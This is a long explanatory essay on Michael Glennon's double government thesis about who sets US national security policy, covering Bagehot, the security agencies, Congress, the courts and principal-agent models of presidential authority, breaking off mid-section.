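# The Double Government Thesis: Who Sets National Security Policy When Administrations Change

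## What does it mean to say that a country has a double government?

A country has a double government when the institutions that appear to govern it make few of the decisions and less visible institutions make most of them. The English journalist Walter Bagehot used the phrase in 1867 for Britain, where Queen Victoria was the monarch but the Cabinet governed. Michael Glennon, an American professor of international law and former legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, revived it in 2014 to explain how the United States makes national security policy. His double government thesis is that a few hundred senior officials in the military, the intelligence agencies, the diplomatic service and law enforcement set that policy, and that Congress, the president and the courts mostly go along with it.

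Glennon came to the thesis by asking why security policy stayed much the same under Barack Obama, who had won office promising to change it. The political scientist Clifford Bob recalls in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy* that Obama vowed as a candidate to halt torture, close the prison at Guantánamo Bay and avoid wars of choice. The torture stopped, but *National Security and Double Government* (Glennon, 2014) lists pages of policies that Obama kept from George W. Bush. Guantánamo stayed open, and in 2009 the administration decided to keep holding about fifty terrorism suspects there without trial. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected the telephone records of millions of Verizon customers every day, under an order that forbade the company to reveal it. By September 2012 Obama had authorised 283 drone strikes in Pakistan, about six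 times Bush's total.

### Bagehot's Britain

Glennon took the idea of double government from Bagehot's *The English Constitution*, a Victorian study of British government. Bagehot argued that to understand an old constitution, one must divide it into two kinds of parts. The dignified parts "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and the efficient parts do the governing. In Britain the monarchy was the chief dignified part, with the House of Lords some way behind it, and the efficient part was the House of Commons and above all the Cabinet. Bagehot thought the two standard textbook accounts failed to describe how Britain was governed in practice. In one, different people made the laws, carried them out and judged cases under them. In the other, King, Lords and Commons held one another in balance.

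Bagehot defined the Cabinet as a committee of the legislature that served as the executive. Ministers who needed laws to govern could therefore get them passed, and he called this near-complete fusion of executive and legislative power the "efficient secret" of the constitution. The Queen chose her ministers in theory, but in practice the Commons chose them and could remove them. The Cabinet met in private and usually kept no minutes.

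Bagehot argued for keeping the Queen because a constitution has to gain authority before it can use any, and the dignified parts gain it. They "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". He gave two reasons why they are good at this. First, he thought most people find the useful business of government dull and respond to theatre, and a family on a throne is easier to understand than a cabinet. Second, people readily obey what is old, so an ancient institution already has a loyalty that a new one would have to earn. He therefore thought an old country does best to let its ancient institutions attract loyalty while newer ones govern.

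Bagehot wrote that the monarchy let Britain's real rulers change "without heedless people knowing it". He called the country a "disguised republic" and remarked that a London cabman told to drive to Downing Street would probably never have heard of the street.

This argument rested on Bagehot's low opinion of the public. He called the lower and middle orders "narrow-minded, unintelligent, incurious" compared with the educated "ten thousand", and invited doubters to try out an idea on the housemaid and the footman. He thought the masses would almost tremble if they knew how close they already were to electing their government. But he believed that only a "deferential" nation, in which the many leave the choice of rulers to a few, needed the pageantry. In New England, where people were comfortable and well schooled, he thought voters could choose a good legislature without it.

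Bagehot did not flatter the few either. He thought the middle-class electors of his day were "the last people in the world" a nation would choose if it saw them drawn up in a row. (Glennon quotes these words as though Bagehot had meant the labouring poor.) The public obeyed the spectacle of court and aristocracy, and this obedience benefited the plain men who held the power and followed behind in "second-rate carriages".

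Glennon suspects that Bagehot exaggerated how well Britain's real government was concealed. Few Britons in 1867 can have believed that Queen Victoria governed, and the 658 members of the House of Commons could hardly have hidden that they did. "Big groups keep big secrets poorly," Glennon writes. He still borrows Bagehot's general pattern, in which one set of institutions provides legitimacy while another, which grew up beside it, produces results.

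### The American version

Glennon also changes the names, because he finds "dignified" and "efficient" too flattering to some American institutions. He calls Congress, the presidency and the courts the Madisonian institutions, after James Madison, the main architect of the US Constitution. He calls the several hundred officials at the top of the security agencies the Trumanite network, after President Harry Truman, under whom the modern agencies took shape.

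The larger change is that power moves in the opposite direction. In Britain it passed from a hereditary monarch to ministers who answered to an elected chamber. Behind the show, Bagehot wrote, the public was governed by "men like themselves, chosen by themselves". In the United States, Glennon argues, power has passed from the elected branches to unelected officials, and the country is heading toward "greater centralization, less accountability, and emergent autocracy". Seeing through the pageant would have shown a Victorian that voters counted for more than they supposed, but if Glennon is right, it shows an American that they count for less. This helps explain the difference in tone between the two books. Bagehot rather admired the arrangement, while Glennon, who began his career as a Senate lawyer in 1973, told his university's magazine, Tufts Now, "I feel a great sense of loss."

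Glennon keeps Bagehot's worry about the voters. He points out that Madison's system of checks assumed an informed and engaged public that would elect people willing to defend the powers of their own branch. To show that the public falls short of this, he cites several surveys, including a 2011 *Newsweek* test in which 70% of Americans did not know that the Constitution is the supreme law of the land. The surveys show ignorance of civics, but they are not evidence that this ignorance leads people to defer to security officials.

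The analogy is also strained because presidents refuse things and give orders. Bagehot's Queen never refused a bill, and she would have had to sign her own death warrant if both Houses had sent it to her. Glennon accepts this difference, and in the Tufts Now interview he calls cases such as the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which Obama personally ordered, exceptions to a norm of deference. His claim is therefore about how decisions are usually made. That makes it more cautious than Bagehot's but also harder to refute, because any single act of presidential will can be counted as an exception. Before writing the book, Glennon sent a short draft to friends, mostly veterans of the CIA, the State Department and the military, and all of them told him he was right, though as friends they may have been inclined to agree.

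### The agencies and the people who staff them

Most of the institutions Glennon describes date from the first years of the Cold War. The National Security Act of 1947 placed the armed services under a single Secretary of Defense and created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to gather and assess foreign intelligence. It gave a modern form to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of senior officers that advises the president. It also set up the National Security Council, where the president meets the main security officials to coordinate policy. Truman secretly created the NSA in 1952 to monitor communications abroad.

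Conservatives were the first to object that the new national security institutions might escape the control of elected officials, and they did so while the institutions were being created. Senator Edward Robertson of Wyoming feared that the new intelligence agency could grow into an American "gestapo", and Truman accepted an amendment that denied the CIA any police or internal security role. Liberals such as Senator Hubert Humphrey were impatient with "legalistic arguments about where the power rests" when, in their view, Stalin could strike at any moment. Truman also had doubts, because half the members of the National Security Council were to come from the military and he expected presidents to find their advice hard to ignore even though it was not binding.

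These agencies employ career officials, who stay when the government changes, and political appointees, who owe their jobs to the administration in office and usually leave with it. According to Glennon, a president can fill only 3,000 to 4,000 posts across the whole government, including domestic departments. In 2004 the Defense Department and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees, of whom 247, or about one in 2,700, were political appointees. Glennon concludes that the bureaucracy has to supply most of the people who direct it. The ratio alone doesn't show that career officials are in command, since a few people can direct a large organization, as generals do in an army. Much depends on how far the appointees must rely on their subordinates for information and options.

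The Trumanite network also includes people outside the career service. Glennon counts the roughly 175 professional staff of the National Security Council as members. Some are career officials, and others are "in-and-outers" (appointees, academics, think-tank analysts and officers on loan from other agencies). He names sixteen people who held senior posts under both Bush and Obama. One of them, Robert Gates, was Bush's last Secretary of Defense and Obama's first, a political appointee both times. Obama could have picked somebody else, and his decision to keep Gates may show how small the pool of acceptable candidates was, or it may show that he got the man he wanted. We cannot tell which from a list of names.

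### Plots, presidents and the deep state

Glennon argues that the officials in this network respond quite openly to incentives created by law and politics, and that the network has no leader or formal structure. He denies that there was any "dark plot" to take power from the elected branches, so evidence that nobody plotted anything does not count against the thesis. The Law Gazette's reviewer of *National Security and Double Government* thought that the title suggested a conspiracy theory but found the substance "more prosaic". Because the group has no leader or membership list, it has no clear boundary, and whether a given official belongs to it is partly a matter of judgement.

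Glennon thinks the president, like Congress, has lost control of national security policy. Some people mistake his thesis for a complaint that presidents have too much power. Critics in the Nixon years made that complaint when they spoke of an "imperial presidency", meaning a White House that had taken powers over war and secrecy that belonged to Congress. Glennon thinks the country has moved past that stage. In *From Imperial Presidency to Double Government* (2014), on the Oxford University Press blog, he recalled the Watergate question of what the president knew and when he knew it, and judged that the answer now matters little.

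If presidents hold the power, policy should change when a new president wants it to, whereas if officials hold it, policy should stay the same. The record from Bush to Obama looks more like the second case, although a new president may also come to like powers he criticised under a predecessor. Limiting the president's authority makes sense as a remedy for an imperial presidency, but under a double government it could leave officials freer than before.

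The most important confusion today is between double government and the "deep state". The phrase translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, and the Wordorigins entry *deep state* (2025) dates its first known appearances in English to 1997. The historian Ryan Gingeras explains in *In the Hunt for the "Sultans of Smack"* (2011) that people in Turkey commonly use it for "criminal" or "rogue" elements that have forced their way into power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes an alleged network of officers, spies, police, journalists, business people and mafia figures who work outside the law to subvert any government that threatens their interests.

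The idea caught on after a car crash in November 1996 revealed that one of Istanbul's most senior policemen and a sitting politician had been travelling with a contract killer and his girlfriend. Gingeras (2019) writes in *How the Deep State Came to America* that the resulting Susurluk scandal exposed the government's recruitment of gangsters to kill in its war against Kurdish militants. It is much less certain that one organisation was behind such crimes. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the evidence "circumstantial at best", and Gingeras notes that the prosecutors who later claimed to have uncovered the organisation, under the name Ergenekon, fabricated evidence.

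Peter Dale Scott, a former Canadian diplomat who taught literature at Berkeley, picked up the phrase "deep state" at a conference in 2006 from the Norwegian scholar Ola Tunander, who linked it to the "dual state", a term that Ernst Fraenkel had used in 1941 for Nazi Germany. Scott applied the phrase to the United States in his 2007 book, *The Road to 9/11*, using it to mean parts of the intelligence community, the oil industry and organised crime. In 2008 he presented his argument on *Infowars*, Alex Jones's conspiracy-minded radio show. By February 2017 Donald Trump's inner circle was using the phrase for its enemies inside the government. A Monmouth poll in 2018 found that only 37% of respondents had heard of the deep state. When the pollsters described it as a group of unelected government and military officials who "secretly manipulate or direct national ...", nearly three in four agreed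 that it existed. That description is broad enough that a person who thinks the CIA murders its opponents could agree with it, and so, more or less, could Glennon.

Glennon and the deep state theorists both believe that unelected officials hold power that the public attributes to elected leaders, and both trace the problem to the early Cold War. But Gingeras points out that Glennon never ties his network to the mafia or global corporations and attaches no importance to the Kennedy assassination. In popular accounts, the deep state resists or bypasses elected leaders, while in Glennon's account officials seldom need to because elected leaders defer to them.

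The difference affects which reforms would work. During the 2024 campaign, Trump promised to "dismantle the deep state" by stripping thousands of federal employees of their job protections so that he could fire them at will, according to *State Secrecy Explains the Origins of the 'Deep State' Conspiracy Theory* in Scientific American. This is the obvious remedy for anyone who blames disloyal individuals. But if Glennon is right, their replacements would face the same incentives and would soon behave in much the same way.

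## How could career officials set security policy under every president?

Career officials could set security policy under every president if they faced the same pressures in each administration and elected leaders usually had reasons to accept their proposals. Glennon argues that both conditions hold in the United States. In his account, emergencies bring decisions to the officials of the Trumanite network because they can act quickly. Secrecy then keeps outsiders from judging those decisions, and career incentives make officials reluctant to abandon programmes. Congress, the courts and the president mostly approve the results while appearing to be in charge, and all of this can happen without a plot.

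### The people in the network

Glennon describes the typical member as someone who has spent a career drafting papers for others to sign and is finally senior enough to have others draft papers for him. He rose because he is clever, diligent and reliable, and being reliable partly means being unlikely to embarrass a superior. Most members have no family money to fall back on, so they have a lot to lose.

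Glennon (2016) wrote in *The Permanent Security State*, an article in *Reason* magazine, that presidents come and go but the national security bureaucracy never leaves. That is true of career officials, but he also counts political appointees as members of the network, and they do leave. Gates left in 2011, and David Petraeus, one of Obama's CIA directors, left in 2012. About 600 of a president's appointees deal with national security, according to *In Matters of National Security, the President No Longer Decides, He Presides*, Boston University School of Law's report of a 2015 lecture by Glennon. The network has several hundred members, so a president who used all of those appointments could replace a good part of it, even if some of the 600 are too junior to belong.

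The word "permanent" therefore describes the jobs and their pressures better than it describes the people. Glennon seems to accept this when he writes that existing policy easily co-opts appointees. Holdovers can also carry a policy from one administration to the next. Vali Nasr, who worked in Obama's State Department, recalled that four voices in the White House Situation Room unanimously favored drone strikes: the CIA, the Pentagon, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan. Glennon adds that for significant periods all four were holdovers from the Bush administration. Similarly, in 2001, two officials left over from Bill Clinton's White House produced the Bush administration's first policy on covert action against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

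Presidents choose which officials to keep, so a president who filled the top posts with outsiders would provide a better test of Glennon's argument. If the outsiders quickly made lasting changes to policy, he would be wrong about how much the jobs shape the people who hold them. His argument would have much better support if they were soon defending the programmes they had inherited.

### Emergencies and blame

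Glennon says emergencies are the main source of the network's power. Congress has to hold hearings and debates, and courts have to wait for briefs and arguments, while officials can meet within the hour. Decisions that seem urgent therefore go to the officials, and the Cold War and then terrorism kept producing them.

Glennon argues that officials also have a reason to make threats look worse than they are. If they protect the country too much, the president has to ask for the taxes to fund it and members of Congress have to vote for them. If they protect it too little and an attack succeeds, the officials themselves take the blame. He concludes that officials will exaggerate real threats and sometimes imagine new ones, and that security programmes will be easier to expand than to shrink.

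Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the chance of a $10 billion attack by one percentage point. On average it would prevent $100 million of damage, a tenth of its cost, so the public should not buy it. But to an official who would lose a career worth $5 million if the attack happened, the programme is worth $50,000 (one per cent of $5 million). If a hundred million taxpayers split the bill equally, that official would pay only $10, and so would gain by backing the programme.

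In general, suppose a programme costs C and cuts the chance of an attack by Δp, and the attack would do damage D. The public should buy the programme when Δp × D > C. An official who would lose L after an attack, and who bears a fraction s of the cost, gains by backing it when Δp × L > s × C. If s is close to zero, the official will back almost any programme that lowers the risk. In the example, the official would back the programme until their share of the cost exceeded 1/20,000.

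An official can benefit from backing a programme even if it does nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 5% and that officials who asked for more protection are half as likely to take the blame. Backing the programme cuts the official's expected loss from $250,000 to $125,000, but the public is no safer. The legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen, whom Glennon quotes, makes this point about vague warnings, which officials pass on so that nobody can accuse them of keeping quiet.

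The argument depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt. One is that the money comes from outside the agency. If the agency has a fixed budget, and the same billion could have paid for a programme that cut the risk by two points, the official loses $50,000 by choosing the weaker programme. Officials should therefore exaggerate less when they have to compete for funds. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on threat inflation from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the hopeful version of this, in which the air force corrects the army's exaggerations because it fears the money will come out of its own budget.

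The other assumption is that officials suffer after a failure. George Tenet was running the CIA on 11 September 2001 and kept the job until 2004. If most officials survive a disaster, L is small. They may still dread an inquiry, but finding out how much they have to fear would require comparing careers before and after major failures.

A larger difficulty is that elected leaders face much the same incentives, so they may exaggerate threats without any help from officials. A member of Congress who votes against a programme just before an attack may lose the next election, while taxpayers bear the cost of a vote in favour. Bob points out that Bush's own appointees pressed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support the war in Iraq. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the 2019 book *Clear and Present Safety* describes threat inflation as the joint work of policymakers, politicians,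 journalists and academics. In the Cato Institute chapter's account, political leaders first exaggerate dangers to win support for an ambitious foreign policy, and the security agencies that grow up around that policy then exaggerate to protect themselves. If this is right, threat inflation could be common even in a country where elected leaders were firmly in control.

Glennon's evidence that threat inflation happens is mostly about spending. He reports that the defence budget grew by 67% in real terms over about a decade, to a level 50% above its Cold War average, so it must have begun the decade about 10% below that average. Spending had therefore fallen, but only modestly for a country whose main enemy had collapsed, which fits the idea that programmes shrink slowly. The figures don't show how much of the later growth was excessive, since that depends on how dangerous the enemy was. Glennon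 concedes that he does not know how far officials inflated the threats behind Obama's policies, because the information is secret.

The Cato Institute chapter suggests a better test. Exaggerating a danger should work when a policy benefits a few organised groups and spreads the burden across many people. It should fail when the burden on some people is heavy, because they have a reason to find out whether the danger is real. Young men who were likely to be drafted learned more about the Vietnam War than others and were more likely to oppose it. It would count against the incentive argument if voters examined a war fought by conscripts no more closely than one fought by volunteers on borrowed money.

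### Secrecy

Outsiders could correct exaggerated claims about threats, but most cannot see the evidence. The Cato Institute chapter notes that few organisations can afford to find out where a foreign country keeps its missiles, so the public learns about threats mainly from the government or from analysts close to it. Glennon compares this to buying insurance when the only adviser is the company that sells it. Outside experts usually lack security clearances, and people who have held them must submit their writing for review before they publish it. By 1988, more than three million current and former federal employees had signed secrecy agreements.

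Secrecy also hides who made a decision. American law required the government to stop military aid to any country where a coup had taken place, but after the army overthrew Egypt's president in July 2013, the administration chose not to determine whether there had been one. A reporter repeatedly asked State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki who had made that choice, and she would say only that the "national security team" had agreed to it. Glennon argues that no one is accountable when a whole team shares responsibility.

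But Glennon undercuts this step later in the same article. He writes that anyone with an internet connection can find all the material needed to judge drone strikes as a general policy, along with 95% of the other issues that officials face. If so, secrecy hides operational details and the names of those responsible, and policies survive mainly because voters do not look for the material. Leaks offer one way to test the two explanations. If secrecy was keeping a policy in place, the policy should change once the public learns of it.

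### Why existing programmes continue

Pressures inside the network favour existing policy. The officials Glennon describes work nights and weekends on one crisis after another and have no time to reconsider basic assumptions. Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War, wrote that he and his colleagues "often did not have time to think straight". Officials also risk embarrassment if they propose a new policy and it fails, whereas the embarrassment of a failed old policy can be left to whoever started it. That person may be their boss, which is another reason to keep quiet. A large policy also rests on many small ones, and Glennon mentions the prison at Guantánamo Bay as a case in which a president would have to change all of them.

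Officials must also appear tough. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, warned the economist John Kenneth Galbraith about always advising against force. Galbraith felt that this reputation made him an outsider on security questions. Leslie Gelb, a former Assistant Secretary of State, later said he had supported the Iraq war partly because people in foreign policy have incentives to support wars to keep their credibility. Career officials can also wait out a president. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the White House giving orders "and nothing will happen".

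Many of these stories come from memoirs, and many concern Vietnam. They show that the pressures exist but not how often they decide an outcome. Glennon says that disagreement within the network amounts to a difference over neckties, but his own evidence shows that it goes further. He reports that Gates opposed using force in Libya, and that officials can list military adventures that civilians pushed and Pentagon planners resisted. In those cases elected leaders and their appointees wanted war, and the planners were not trying to look tough.

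Glennon's account also gives officials two opposing motives. They should expand programmes if they fear blame for an attack, but leave them unchanged if they fear blame for a new idea. The sixfold increase in drone strikes under Obama fits the first motive better. Glennon can reconcile the two by saying that officials expand existing programmes and avoid unfamiliar ones. That explanation would be weaker if agencies often started new kinds of programmes without an attack or a presidential order to prompt them, or often asked to close old ones.

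### How elected institutions appear to be in charge

Officials still need the public to believe that Congress, the president and the courts decide, because people obey those institutions and have barely heard of the National Security Council. Glennon takes from Bagehot five things that keep this belief alive:

- *Pedigree.* The three branches go back to the framers of the Constitution, whom Americans still revere.
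- *Ritual.* Inaugurations and State of the Union addresses suggest that voters have chosen a policy along with a president.
- *Intelligibility.* A child can understand that one branch makes laws, another carries them out and a third interprets them. Hardly anyone can explain how the agencies agree on a policy.
- *Mystery.* The public does not see what happens in the Oval Office or when the justices meet to decide a case.
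- *Harmony.* Officials and elected leaders avoid public quarrels, because a quarrel damages the reputation of both.

Glennon supports this with polls from the 1990s that asked separately about institutions and the people in them. Only 24% of respondents approved of the members of Congress, but 88% approved of Congress as an institution. For the president and the presidency, the figures were 46% and 96%. He infers that Americans blame individuals when policy disappoints them and keep their faith in the system, so they vote for new people and expect policy to change.

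Elsewhere in the article, though, he explains presidents' reluctance to confront the agencies by citing a poll in which 76% of the public had confidence in the military, 36% in the presidency and 10% in Congress. But if the military is that popular, the agencies have less need to rely on Congress for prestige. Perhaps the public admires soldiers and spies but not the officials who direct them, though the poll did not measure that.

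Harmony is the easiest of the five to test. In the Cato Institute podcast episode *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*, Glennon says the image of harmony collapsed in the Trump years. If the network depended on that image, it should have lost power when presidents and officials began to attack each other openly. If it kept its power, harmony was less important than he thought.

### Congress

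Members of Congress have to hold opinions on everything from Syrian rebels to taxes on medical devices, so they rely on security specialists, most of whom work for the agencies. According to Glennon, officials draft security bills for members to introduce, help write the final compromise texts and wait outside the chamber during debates to supply arguments. After the 2012 attack on the American mission in Benghazi, members of the House Intelligence Committee asked the CIA director for talking points to use with reporters.

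Members of Congress also fear that if an attack follows a vote to restrain the agencies, voters will remember how they voted. Madison expected ambitious legislators to defend the powers of Congress, but Glennon thinks their main ambition is re-election and that going along with the agencies is safer. In 1983 the Supreme Court made it harder for Congress to resist by striking down the legislative veto, which had let it block arms sales and other executive actions without the president's signature.

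Glennon calls congressional oversight dysfunctional, a word he takes from the 9/11 Commission. The intelligence committees receive secret briefings, but members must read the documents in secure rooms and leave their notes behind, and they usually can't tell colleagues outside the committee what they learn. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who served in Bush's Justice Department, thinks the system works better. He has written that nothing significant happens in American intelligence without the committees, or some of their members, knowing about it. Glennon answers that outsiders can't check this, and that his own years as a Senate lawyer led him to a very different conclusion. Even if Goldsmith is right, a committee can know about a programme without being able to stop it.

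To show that oversight works, we would need cases in which Congress rejected something that the agencies and the White House both wanted, and enforced its refusal. The Boland Amendments of the 1980s come close, because Congress used them to cut off money for the rebels the CIA was backing in Nicaragua. But officials on the National Security Council staff then secretly found other money for the rebels, which became part of the Iran-Contra scandal.

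### The courts

Glennon argues that courts usually dismiss lawsuits over security programmes before deciding whether the programmes are legal. They rely mainly on three doctrines. Under the rule on standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a case if disclosing it would harm national security, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result. Under the political question doctrine, judges leave some disputes, especially over war, to the elected branches.

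Standing is a particular obstacle for people who think the government is secretly watching them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs' fear of interception was too speculative. Nine months later, three senators wrote that the government had secretly interpreted the law to allow more surveillance than the public knew, and that it was probably collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year.

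A federal court used two of these doctrines to dismiss a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, over an NSA programme that searches internet traffic entering and leaving the country. A judge first dismissed the suit in 2015 for lack of standing, although the plaintiffs took part in more than a trillion international communications a year. The Intercept's *Two ACLU Defeats Highlight Judiciary's Lopsided Deference to Executive Branch Secrecy* (2015) quotes a lawyer on the plaintiffs' side who called the reasoning "a classic catch-22", since almost nobody can prove secret surveillance unless the government admits to it. An appeals court revived the case, and the lower court dismissed it again in 2019 over state secrets, as SecurityWeek recounts. The Supreme Court then declined to hear it, according to AllSides' *SCOTUS Says Domestic Spying Is Too Secret To Be Challenged in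 Court* (2023).

Judges have dismissed, as political questions, claims under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep troops in combat without Congress's approval. Glennon finds only one case in which a court halted a military campaign. In 1973 Justice William O. Douglas ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia, and the rest of the Supreme Court reversed him nine hours later.

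Some plaintiffs do get further. Gulet Mohamed, an American teenager stranded in Kuwait by the no-fly list, sued the government, and in 2014 Judge Anthony Trenga refused to dismiss the case. The Intercept's *Judge Says Government Can't Use State Secrets to Toss No-Fly List Challenge* (2014) quotes him as saying that the state secrets privilege was "not a doctrine of sovereign immunity". Such refusals were rare. Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* first described this one as the only refusal on record, then added a correction noting one earlier instance.

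The law was still unsettled in 2026. Three Muslims in Southern California had sued the FBI, claiming that it used an informant to spy on people because of their religion. The Supreme Court had already ruled that the surveillance statute does not displace the state secrets privilege, but in *CAC Reacts to Supreme Court Ruling in FBI v. Fazaga*, Constitutional Accountability Center welcomed the Court's decision to leave other questions open. An appeals court later revived some of the claims. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court whether a judge must use the secret evidence to rule on the merits before dismissing such a claim. The justices did not answer. Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) reports that in April they set aside the appeals court's ruling and sent the case back, after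 the government said that the informant had withdrawn his account.

Glennon acknowledges that the government has lost some important cases. The Supreme Court struck down Bush's military commissions in 2006 and gave Guantánamo prisoners access to the courts in 2008. But he argues that these rulings freed few people, since by 2010 fewer than 4% of releases from Guantánamo had followed a judge's order. That figure may understate the courts' influence, because the government may have released some prisoners to avoid losing in court. Glennon would be wrong about judicial review if judges regularly ruled on whether security programmes were legal and the agencies then changed those programmes.

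Glennon also thinks that presidents choose judges who will defer to the security agencies. His best example is William Rehnquist, who had worked on the army's surveillance of civilians as a Justice Department lawyer under Nixon. Soon after he joined the Supreme Court, he voted with a 5–4 majority to dismiss a challenge to that surveillance. But a president who wants more freedom to act would also choose deferential judges, and their deference does not always help career officials. In *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh reports a ruling that a public employee could not sue over the executive branch's alleged use of security clearances to carry out an ideological purge.

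Weak courts and a weak Congress leave security policy to the executive branch, but their weakness doesn't show whether the president or career officials control it there. Critics of the imperial presidency, who think presidents hold too much power, would also expect dismissed lawsuits and timid committees. Glennon's case for double government therefore depends mainly on his claims about the president.

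### A president who could but would not

In Glennon's account, officials can shape security policy without disobeying the president. He says that Obama could have ordered a complete reversal of policy but would not have, because the consequences would have been too severe. Officials usually write the orders that presidents give them, and they decide which options a president sees. A president who rejects their advice is overruling people who know more about the subject, and will take the blame if an attack follows. Glennon expects that if Obama had cancelled Bush's policies in his first days in office, officials would have joined the outcry and some would have resigned. Obama's staff feared such resignations during the 2009 review of the Afghanistan war.

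Glennon's main example of a president who tried is Clinton, who moved to end the ban on gay people in the armed forces soon after taking office. The military and Congress objected so strongly that he accepted the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" compromise. This shows that defying the military can seriously hurt a president politically. It also suggests that Congress has more power than Glennon allows, because opposition there helped force Clinton to retreat.

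Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, finds the theory only partly correct. In her *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, she writes that presidents have ample power and that the White House actually led recent policy changes on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Glennon would call these exceptions, but if presidents can change course on issues as important as Iran and Cuba whenever they care enough, their control is hard to call nominal.

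A president who leaves a policy alone supports Glennon's case only if he did so because he feared the consequences of changing it, not because he agreed with the officials. To know which, we need evidence of what the president wanted. Glennon quotes Obama telling his advisers that "the CIA gets what it wants" when the agency asked to expand its drone programme. Obama may have been giving in to the agency, or he may have wanted the expansion too.

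## How can a president have the final say and still not decide?

A president can have the final say and still not decide if he knows too little to choose a policy himself, or if officials offer him a single policy that he can only accept or refuse. Standard models of these two situations give an exact meaning to Glennon's claim that presidents control security policy only in name. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) covers the first situation, mainly in companies, and *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) covers the second, in local votes on public spending. Applying these models to the White House is therefore an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

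### A president who knows too little

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over the result. Aghion and Tirole argue that when a subordinate knows much more than the boss, the boss keeps formal authority but the subordinate has real authority. The boss can always reverse the subordinate's choice, but an ill-informed boss who does so may end up with something worse.

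Suppose a president and an agency face several possible policies that look alike until somebody studies them. Some would be disastrous, so nobody wants to pick one at random. The president learns enough to choose with probability E, and the agency learns enough with probability e. There are three possible results:

- With probability E, the president knows enough and picks the policy he likes best.
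- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agency knows enough. It proposes its own favourite, and the president approves because that is better on average than doing nothing.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows enough and nothing happens.

If E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the president chooses 10% of the time, the agency chooses 81% of the time, and nothing happens in the other 9%. The president has formal authority over every decision, but the agency has real authority over 81% of them. A president's control is nominal in this sense when (1 − E)e is close to 1.

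How much the president loses depends on what the agency's choices are worth to him. If his own choice is worth 1 and the agency's is worth a on average, he can expect E + (1 − E)e × a, which is 0.1 + 0.81a with these numbers, ignoring the time he spends. When a = 0.9, he has capable officials who want roughly what he wants, and he can expect 0.83. When a = 0.2, he can expect 0.26 and has lost control of policy.

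Suppose a president overrules an agency only on the one question in ten that he has studied. He approves its other nine proposals whether he trusts the agency's expertise or has lost control of it, so his approval rate cannot be used to distinguish the two.

The approval rates would differ a little if a were the chance that the president and the agency have the same favourite, because he would sometimes study a question and agree with the agency. He would approve 99% of proposals when a = 0.9 and 92% when a = 0.2. But a president who studied 80% of questions, with a = 0.9, would also approve 92%, so even an exact count of approvals would not settle the matter unless we knew how often he had studied the question.

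### Why he might not look harder

A president who distrusts an agency should study its proposals more closely. In the model, studying a question is worth 1 − ea to him, because he gets his preferred option instead of the outcome he could otherwise expect. With e = 0.9, this value is 0.19 for a president who trusts the agency (a = 0.9) and 0.82 for one who distrusts it (a = 0.2). If the effort of extra study rises in proportion to how much he already does, a president who would choose E = 0.1 when he trusts the agency would choose about 0.43 when he distrusts it. The agency would then get its way 51% of the time instead of 81%, even if its staff worked as hard as before.

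A president will approve nearly everything from an agency whose aims differ from his only if something keeps him from examining its proposals. He may not realise how far their aims differ, he may be too busy, or the decision may be urgent. Aghion and Tirole analyse a case in which the boss can start investigating only after the proposal arrives. The shorter the period in which the decision is useful, the sooner he gives up and approves. They add that an official with a plan the boss would dislike might gain by submitting it late. This is close to Glennon's account of emergencies, and it suggests that presidents should be most suspicious of last-minute proposals.

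The agency may also have a reason to keep the president uninformed. Suppose it could share background information that would make a question easier for him to study. It gains by sharing only if his favourite policy is worth more to it than a fraction e of the value of its own favourite, where e is the probability that officials find a policy they like. If e is 0.9, the president's favourite must be worth more than 90% as much to the agency as its own. The higher e is, the less the agency gains by sharing.

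Some overseers prefer not to know what the agencies they oversee are doing. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, tried to give Senator John Stennis, one of the agency's main overseers in Congress, a full account of its operations abroad. Johnson (2003) recounts in *Governing in the Absence of Angels* that Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" Stennis gave up real authority willingly rather than losing it, but the voters he represented had no say in the matter.

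A boss with trustworthy staff may also do better by interfering less, because in the model, officials who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good policies. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations give the boss more subordinates than he can properly supervise, since an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. They treat the gap between formal and real authority as ordinary, and mention in passing that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. If that is right, it is not enough for Glennon to show that officials make most security decisions. He also needs to show that officials' preferences are poorly aligned with presidents' on the decisions presidents care about.

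### A president who can only say yes or no

In Romer and Rosenthal's standard case, a school superintendent proposes a budget to local voters, who are in the president's position and have complete information. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, and no one else can propose a rival budget. The superintendent can therefore ask for more than most voters want, as long as they like it at least as much as the fallback.

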